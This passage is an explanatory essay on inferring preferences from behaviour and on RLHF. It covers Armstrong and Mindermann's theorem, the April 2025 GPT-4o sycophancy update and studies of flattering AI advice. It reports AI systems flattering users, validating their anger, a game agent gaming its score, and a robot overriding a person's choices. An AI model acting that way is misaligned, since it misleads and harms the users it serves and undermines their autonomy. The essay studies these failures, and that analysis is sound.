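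### Noisy choice

Most later methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she values more.

Suppose a woman can have cake or salad for lunch. Cake is worth 2 to her and salad is worth 1. If β is 1, she picks cake with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 percent. If β is 3, the probability is 95 percent, and if β is 0, she picks at random. This model rules out the constant reward, which predicts that she will pick each about half the time. In a version that Ramachandran and Amir developed, the observer starts with several candidate reward functions and updates the probability of each after every lunch.

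But from 73 cakes in 100 lunches, we can infer only the product of β and the difference in value. She may value cake 1 unit more than salad with a β of 1, or 10 units more with a β of 0.1. She could also value salad 1 unit more than cake with a β of −1, which would mean that she tends to pick what she values less.

The 27 salads also have more than one interpretation. Computer scientists often treat them as errors. According to Rawat and Rust, economists use the same formula but usually assume that the woman always chose what was best for her, given factors the economists couldn't observe. Perhaps she had eaten a large breakfast on those days. So a computer scientist and an economist can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether she ever made a mistake.

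### Three people who always choose cake

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They then give the observer the huge advantage of knowing what she would do in every situation. He has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

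If nothing limits the choice of planner, any reward function will do. Whatever *R* he picks, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does. Here are three explanations of a woman who always takes the cake:

| | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Perverse lover of salad | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
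| Person with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards |

Someone who wanted to help her should bring cake to the first woman and salad to the second. It wouldn't matter to the third.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this policy doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue roughly as follows.

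1. Any explanation that fits can be used to calculate her behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so a description of her behaviour alone is hardly longer than the simplest explanation.
2. A few more lines turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. For the first, give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and say that she maximises reward.
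3. So all three are about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Whatever the true explanation is, reversing both the rewards and the planner gives another that fits equally well and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than those in the table, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Even without this conjecture, step 4 means that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

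The argument does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true explanation, making that explanation the simplest, but they would already have to know which explanation was true. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. They also find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

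A forum post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares it with physics. If two physical theories make the same predictions, no evidence will favour one over the other, but an engineer can use either. The choice between two accounts of a person's preferences matters even if they predict the same behaviour, because we want to know what she prefers in order to do something for her.

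### Where the missing premise comes from

Nobody seriously thinks that the woman is perfectly perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that her behaviour doesn't rule it out. Suppose an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer cake by 1 or salad by 1, and assumes that β is 1. After she takes cake three times in a row, he should be about 95 percent sure that she prefers it. If he considers a β of −1 just as likely as a β of 1, he stays at 50 percent however many lunches he watches. If he initially gives perversity a 1 percent chance, his confidence that she prefers cake approaches 99 percent as she keeps taking it, but never exceeds that.

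If he asked her what she wants, her answer would be more behaviour for him to interpret. The observer in the theorem already knows what she would say to any question, and he still needs an assumption about how her words relate to what she wants.

Looking at how a person's brain reaches a decision might help us infer her values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we know much less about what activity in a human brain stands for.

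People attribute preferences and mistakes to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Assuming only that people are rational isn't enough. It would rule out the second and third women in the table, but not the first, who never makes a mistake. The shopper who picked up the wrong tin of coffee would then have wanted that tin.

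### Building in particular biases

One approach is to list the mistakes that people are known to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add false beliefs and temptation to the noisy-choice model. To represent temptation, they divide the value of a reward delayed by *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. People in the model can therefore change their minds as rewards get closer.

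For example, suppose *k* is 1 and a woman values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is one step further along the same route. When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the meal 10/5 = 2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still one step away, is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. A person who foresees this may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

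Evans and colleagues gave their program a record of three trips. The person ate doughnuts on two of them and took the longer route to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as random noise.

They then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent said the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Other experiments gave better evidence. In those, people explained such trips in much the same ways as the program did. For instance, people suggested that the person gave in to temptation or didn't know that a restaurant was closed.

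If an observer knows how a person is biased, that person's mistakes can help reveal her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can try for either of two rewards near a hole. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her behaviour wouldn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person would go for the reward she prefers, so an observer could tell which one it is.

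But an observer who assumes the wrong bias can make things worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. He underestimated how long it would take. A program that attributed his behaviour to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he could write it again.

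### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn how people plan instead of telling it. They still needed assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows what the person wants in some of those tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

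They tested this on simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some of these people were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and some also acted partly at random. The table shows the average share of the available reward that a program collected when it acted on the rewards it had inferred.

| Assumption about how people plan | Share of possible reward |
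|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67% |
| They follow the noisy-choice model | 80% |
| Learned from tasks where the rewards are known | 90% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned, without that starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model, but it failed almost completely without an assumption about what people want or how well they plan.

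All the programs in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning. An exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning did better than both successful learning methods for every simulated person who didn't act at random, including the biased ones. When the simulated people acted partly at random, the exact calculation's score fell to as little as 9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that programs will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. They also acknowledged that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine the assumption that makes learning possible.

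### How wrong can the model be?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked this out mathematically. An inference that assumes people always act optimally can tolerate none. With the noisy-choice model, the inferred rewards will identify a person's best actions even if she doesn't follow the model exactly, as long as she takes her best action most often and every other action at least sometimes. But recovering her complete ranking of plans requires everything in the model except β to be correct.

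A daily smoker who wishes she didn't smoke does not meet the condition if not smoking really is best by her own standards, because she takes her best action least often. The noisy-choice model therefore works for occasional lapses but not for the strong, regular temptations that people most often want help with.

An observer can also misjudge a person's values by assuming the wrong discount factor, γ. Suppose cake is worth 5 to a woman at lunch, while salad is worth 2 at lunch and brings a health benefit worth *h* next year. If she takes the cake, 5 is at least 2 + γ*h*. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 will conclude that *h* is at most about 3.3. If γ is really 0.5, *h* could be as high as 6. So he may think she hardly cares about her health, when she cares about it a good deal but discounts the future heavily. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models is guaranteed to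 identify the best actions correctly if the discount factor is wrong, though researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

This result requires the inferred rewards to be exactly right about which actions are best, though Skalse and Abate expected a small error in the discount factor to do only a little harm. Their later work makes small errors in general look more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity or all the error will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

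### Spoiling someone's dinner to learn what she likes

More recently, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an observer could do better by interfering. They consider someone who repeatedly chooses among options, such as restaurants, and learns from the good or bad results. The observer sees only her choices.

They first suppose that the diner misjudges her meals in a fixed way. If a restaurant serves good meals 60 percent of the time, and she recognises 90 percent of them but mistakes 30 percent of its bad meals for good, she will think she has eaten well on 0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 66 percent of her visits. An unbiased diner would behave identically in a town where each restaurant really served good meals as often as the first diner thinks it does. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't know how good the restaurants are can never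 tell the two diners apart by watching them.

Confirmation bias is different, because what the diner notices depends on what she already believes. If she is nearly certain that a restaurant is good, she overlooks almost every bad meal there. The observer can test for this by arranging a long run of bad meals. An unbiased diner eventually goes elsewhere, while a biased diner who is confident enough keeps coming back. After enough bad meals, the observer can tell from her next choice which kind of diner she is, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes. The test can fail for a fixed misperception, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer who only watched could ever detect confirmation bias.

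This is an advance on passive observation, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because it holds even when the observer knows what the diner would do after any number of bad meals. The test works because Biechy and colleagues allow only two explanations of her return. A third would be that she notices every bad meal and goes back out of loyalty to the owner. The method also has the obvious drawback that the diner has to eat the meals, although Biechy and colleagues describe a gentler version that never overrides her choices.

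Other researchers have tried to adjust β according to how far they trust a choice. Earlier methods often set one value for a whole type of situation, so a question likely to trigger a bias counts for less whoever answers it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about people's ratings of AI answers, objects that this also discards the responses of people who avoided the bias, and proposes adjusting β for each response instead. That seems sensible, but recognising which responses are biased requires an assumption of the kind that the theorem shows can't come from behaviour alone.

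### When is a choice a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". But this conflates the step from choice to preference with the step from preference to what is desirable. Their theorem concerns the first step. If the woman secretly prefers salad, that is a fact about her psychology, however hard it is to discover. With a perfect solution, we would know that the man who counts passing cars wants to count them more than anything else, but we could still ask whether counting cars is worth wanting.

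But the two steps aren't completely independent, because an observer has to decide which choices are mistakes before he can say what someone prefers. Sometimes he can do this without any view about what is good for her, as with the coffee shopper and the graduate student, who were both mistaken by the standard of their own aims.

Temptation is a harder case. Evans and colleagues take the woman's preferences to be the values she would give to the doughnut and the café if she didn't discount for delay. On that assumption, going into the doughnut shop was a mistake. But another observer could say that her impatience is part of what she wants, and that she got what she most wanted at the moment she arrived. The same disagreement can arise over the woman who discounts next year's health by half. Both observers can predict everything she will do, so they aren't disagreeing about her behaviour.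 To call her impatience an error, the first observer has to put her long-run preferences ahead of her immediate ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with the user of a feed. That is a judgement about which of her desires should count, though it assumes much less than a theory of what is good for everybody. Calling the car counter mistaken would require a stronger standard, because he has no such conflict between desires.

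Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation of behaviour "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Evans and colleagues also checked their program against the opinions of ordinary people, although they hoped that researchers would find alternatives. The method therefore depends on a panel of judges who give their opinion on what somebody else wants and where she went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such judgements are very stable. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which of two gambles it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program that agrees with such a panel has learned how those people attribute preferences, but they may all be making the same mistake.

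It matters who decides what counts as a mistake, because a system that classifies someone's choices as errors has a reason to prevent them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. In their framework, even failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding what she wants, and they admit that it does not yet account for her mental integrity or her right to decide for herself. If the robot concludes that the woman at lunch loves salad but has a weakness for cake, it will take the cake away. It would do the same to a wowho simply likes cake if it started from the wrong assumption about how she makes mistakes.

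## Training AI assistants on people's preferences

Companies that build AI assistants can learn what people want by showing them two answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. The best-known way to train an assistant on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on the same noisy-choice model as the lunch example, with answers in place of cake and salad.

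### From comparisons to an assistant

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a huge collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers usually train it next to imitate good answers. RLHF then has three steps, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) summarise in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
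2. The developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score *r*. Fitting it means adjusting the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

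P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose a man asks for an opinion of his short story, and the model writes three replies. Reply A praises the dialogue and suggests a new ending, B only lists faults, and C summarises the plot. If 80 percent of raters prefer A to B, A's score is higher than B's by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If 60 percent prefer B to C, B's score is higher than C's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Setting C's score at 0 gives B 0.41 and A 1.79. The reward model then predicts that 86 percent of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

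Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score therefore doesn't measure how good a reply is, and three terrible replies could get the same scores as three excellent ones.

In the third step, developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting far from the model it started as, because it may otherwise find odd replies that the reward model overrates. If *c* is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training is:

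new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*c*)

### Raters who disagree

Suppose an assistant can answer a medical question briefly or at length. A developer hires 60 raters who like short answers and choose them 90 percent of the time, and 40 who want to understand the details and choose short answers 20 percent of the time. Together they choose the short answer in 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 percent of comparisons, so it scores 0.49 higher. The developer would get the same result from 100 people who each mildly preferred short answers, choosing them 62 percent of the time. If the developer had instead hired 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second, the short answer would have won 48 percent of comparisons and scored slightly lower. The ranking depends on whom the developer hired, and the scores don't show this.

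Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. If the two answers were equally likely before training and *c* is 1, the trained assistant gives the short answer 62 percent of the time. If *c* is 0.1, it does so 99 percent of the time. People who want the details will then almost never get them, unless something in the prompt shows which kind of person is asking.

Real users disagree about how AI systems should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied PRISM, a dataset that includes a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, but only 49 percent mentioned it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to state unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human-like the system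 should be and how strict its safety restrictions should be. The answers were brief and spontaneous, and two people who coded them independently agreed only moderately. But the disagreements over restrictions are unlikely to be coding errors, since some people asked for what others rejected.

### What a label records

A rater's label records which of two answers she picked. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, it doesn't record why, how strongly she felt, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public. She also can't ask for an answer that neither option provides.

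PRISM also asked users to explain their preferences in their own words, which provides some evidence about their reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations from conversations about values or controversial topics, using an AI classifier to assign each explanation any of seven reasons that applied. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations cited agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 percent cited helpfulness, 29.5 percent factual accuracy and 17.4 percent fluency.

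The researchers also used a standard list of ten basic values to estimate how much the chosen and rejected answers differed in the values they expressed. If labels mainly reflected values, people should mention values more often when these differences are larger. But the rate rose from 5.7 percent in the most similar quarter of pairs to 15.5 percent in the next, then fell to 13.9 and 10.4 percent in the two most different quarters.

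Values may have influenced more than 11.4 percent of the choices. A woman who likes an answer about abortion because it agrees with her may sincerely call it helpful, and the classifier would then record her reason as helpfulness. The reasons and the values in each answer are also partly a language model's interpretation. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume a label expresses a value just because the conversation was about values.

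Yao and colleagues instead ask people about their values directly. For their Re3Culture dataset, they recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose a realistic dilemma, ranked the values that mattered to it, and wrote the answer they thought appropriate. A participant from Singapore and another from China, for example, both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. This difference would not appear in a record of their conclusions alone.

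The questions have to be fairly specific, though. Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their values, but their responses predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a particular dilemma only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Also, someone who ranks her values before writing an answer may make the answer fit the ranking, so consistency between the two is weak evidence that the ranking describes what usually motivates her.

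Researchers who train AI systems on preferences often don't say how preferences and values are related. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. They judged that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and that 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, an approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferentist. Only 9 percent based values on principles, and 91 percent didn't specify whose values they meant.

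These figures probably overstate how common the practice is across the field. Smart and colleagues chose papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about training on human feedback. None of the chosen papers was published after 2024. Pairs of readers agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is only modestly better than chance when most papers don't. The figures on how many papers reported the number of raters are also inconsistent.

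A paper can use preferences well without defining values, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without a theory of heat. But the doctor knows that she is measuring temperature and that a hot drink can distort the reading. If a researcher doesn't say whether preferences are evidence of value or are what value consists in, readers can't tell whether a label could ever be wrong. One of the four well-known works carefully described OpenAI's training as aligning a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's raters and researchers, and not with human values in general.

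### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between many users' ratings and the impressions of a few experienced testers. It described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

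A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose one signal scores a candid reply 1 and a flattering reply 0, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them the other way round. If the user ratings count for 40 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. If they count for 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

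Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the update. But some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and they worried about its tone and style. The hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI considered acting on the testers' impressions and holding the update back, but released it because users had responded well.

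By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It later called the release "the wrong call". These details come from OpenAI itself, which describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much users liked the update.

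### What made the testers right

The testers had spent a lot of time with each new model before its release, so they had more of what Hume called practice and comparison than most users did. The users had the advantage of numbers, but most people like being agreed with. If each user is slightly more likely to favour the flattering model than the better one, a larger A/B test will make the wrong result more certain.

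Over the weekend, OpenAI saw how the model was treating people. Like the key in Hume's wine cask, this confirmed that the testers had noticed something real, but it didn't show that what they had noticed was bad. There are at least three standards by which the testers might have been right.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The testers knew it well. By that standard, they were right that the model was misbehaving, but someone could still ask whether OpenAI's rules are good.

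The testers may also have predicted what users would come to think. In its first post, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone can enjoy a compliment at first and be tired of compliments within days. If this is what happened, the testers anticipated users' informed preferences, and a preference theorist can treat the episode as bad measurement.

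But suppose the assistant keeps telling an angry man that his brother has wronged him, and the man never tires of hearing it. He rates every conversation highly and stops speaking to his brother. To say the testers were right about him, we need a view about what is good for him, or what he owes his brother, that doesn't come from his ratings. OpenAI's worries about mental health and risky behaviour seem to rest partly on such judgements. A defender of informed preferences could reply that the man would want something else if he understood his brother's side. That may be true, but feedback on the assistant wouldn't reveal it.

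We also know about the testers' unease because it turned out to be justified. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that proved to be fine. Suppose ten of every hundred updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten but also about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Then only 8 of the 35 updates that made testers uneasy, or 23 percent, would have a serious fault. Such unease would be a good reason to delay a release and investigate, but it wouldn't show that testers are generally better judges than users.

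### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people prefer an assistant that makes their judgement worse. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases. The finding held when they used the judgements of paid online workers as the standard instead of the forum's.

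They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that did one or the other. The table shows how much endorsing replies changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with critical replies.

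| | Imagined conflict, first study | Imagined conflict, second study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

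The replies that people rated more highly also left them less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement. In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human. These participants trusted the reply more, but endorsement affected their judgement of the conflict about as much as it affected everyone else's. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or fair.

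It is fairly clear that participants preferred endorsement, but less clear how much harm it did. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users decided who was wrong, and they are another panel of judges with their own biases. The real conflicts had no such verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they had deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been in the right and had no reason to apologise.

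The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the differences in the table could come from endorsement making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as endorsement.

### Weeks of agreement

A later project that Cheng co-authored did include a neutral assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

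People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to their friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with others. The researchers suggest that an assistant that understood people effortlessly had raised their expectations of everyone else. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

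In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result makes it more plausible that criticism produced part of the difference in their experiments.

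Ibrahim and colleagues also ran something close to Mill's test. They had 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of assistant, without labels and in random order, and choose which one to continue with. Most people (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic assistant, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

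If a short conversation counts as adequate acquaintance, the flatterer wins under Mill's majority rule. Mill could accept that result as a judgement about the pleasure of the conversation, since his test was meant to compare pleasures. But it doesn't show that the flatterer's advice was better, and most of the people who chose the flatterer weren't claiming that it was.

But making an assistant more agreeable doesn't always make people like it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6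 percent, and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

About 400 people then used one of these versions, half to discuss political questions and half to get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and satisfying than the other three. But the two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed small differences.

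The "gap" in the title is also less direct than it sounds. The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions, but the people who gave the ratings were discussing questions with no agreed right answer, such as a four-day working week, or revising a complaint about headphones. The revised emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Someone who found the accurate version tiresome in these conversations may not have been making a mistake.

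### Using preferences alongside other evidence

Developers still have reason to consider what users prefer. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users are often the only people who can tell. A user who asks for a short email and gets a long one can see that she didn't get what she wanted. She is a much worse judge of whether a drug dose in an answer is correct, or whether advice will damage her marriage. Hausman and McPherson's conditions for trusting consumers' choices apply here too. A rater's preference is good evidence when she has the relevant information and isn't responding to something else, such as praise.

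So the sensible defence of RLHF treats labels as one tool among several. OpenAI's list of what it tries to reward includes correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether answers follow the Model Spec and please users. After the GPT-4o episode, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' impressions block a release even when A/B test results are good. These seem to be the right kinds of check, because flattery that wins over users is less likely to help a model pass a test of whether it sticks to a correct answer.

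But the checks don't determine how much each kind of evidence should count. Users' ratings can't establish how much weight those ratings deserve, so someone at the company has to decide when accuracy or a user's longer-term interests should matter more than approval. That decision is a judgement about what is desirable, even if the company doesn't describe it that way.

Most developers still relied heavily on RLHF in 2026, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, although companies disclose little about their methods. Some use direct preference optimisation, which fits the assistant to people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. This saves a step, but it uses the same labels, with the same limits. In Constitutional AI, an AI system compares answers using a written list of principles. An AI judge may be less susceptible to flattery that isn't aimed at it, but somebody still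 has to choose the principles. Researchers have designed methods to preserve disagreement among raters, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say developers have not yet applied them to widely available assistants.

Sycophancy also seems to have persisted after the GPT-4o update. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions on one set of questions 71.7 percent of the time without special instructions and 54.8 percent when told to put accuracy first. Agreement isn't always an error, since users are sometimes right, but the model's opinion evidently depended a good deal on the user's.

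OpenAI first responded to the episode by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over the assistant's personality. Ibrahim and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that either would be enough. Most people chose the sycophantic personality when they were offered a choice, and people who used a sycophantic assistant for three weeks continued to find it helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. The researchers noticed a possible downside only because they also asked about the participants' friends and families.

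## Informed and idealised judgement as the target for AI

If users' approval isn't enough, developers need another target for training an assistant. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Suppose a man tells an assistant to write a letter saying that he never wants to see his brother again. The brother missed the man's wedding, and the man doesn't know that his brother was in hospital that day. The right response depends on which target the developers chose.

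| Target | The assistant does | With the letter, it might |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Write exactly that |
| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | Write something that makes his brother see how hurt he is |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Write the kind of furious letter he has sent before |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Write to ask how his brother is |
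| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Help him to repair the relationship |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society sees it | Consider what is fair to the brother too |

People leave things out of their instructions. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and it did. Researchers rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles, scoring well without finishing the race. A program that grasped intentions would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. Revealed preferences face familiar objections, and Gabriel adds that people's everyday behaviour is little evidence of what they would want in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021)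 argues more broadly that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

Relying on informed preferences solves the problem if the man just didn't know about the hospital. But Gabriel, following Hume, points out that someone can have all the facts, reason flawlessly and still want to harm himself or others. If the man has always hated his brother, hearing about the hospital may not change what he wants. Some philosophers hold that a fully rational person would not choose worthless or cruel ends, but Gabriel thinks they disagree too much about which ends are worthless or cruel for developers to rely on this idea.

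People agree more about interests, since hardly anyone denies that health, security and friendship usually make a life go better. But theft can be in someone's interest, and knowing what is good for a person doesn't settle what they owe other people. So Gabriel prefers moral principles as the target, partly because they can combine the other targets. For instance, an assistant could follow its user's wishes except where this would harm somebody else.

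By "values" he has to mean beliefs about value, because he accepts that developers can only align a system with what people think is good. Those beliefs may be mistaken. Gabriel's answer is that developers shouldn't be looking for the true moral theory. Someone who found it still couldn't expect to convince everybody, since reasonable people differ about how to live, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who rejected it. He looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them:

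- Look for principles that different cultures already support for their own reasons, such as basic human rights.
- Ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.
- Combine people's actual views, by voting or by discussion.

This makes the problem more manageable by replacing the question of what is desirable with that of what people may fairly impose on one another. But people can use the same words for their principles without agreeing on the principles themselves. A review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which Gabriel cites, found that they converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these meant.

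### What people would want if they knew more

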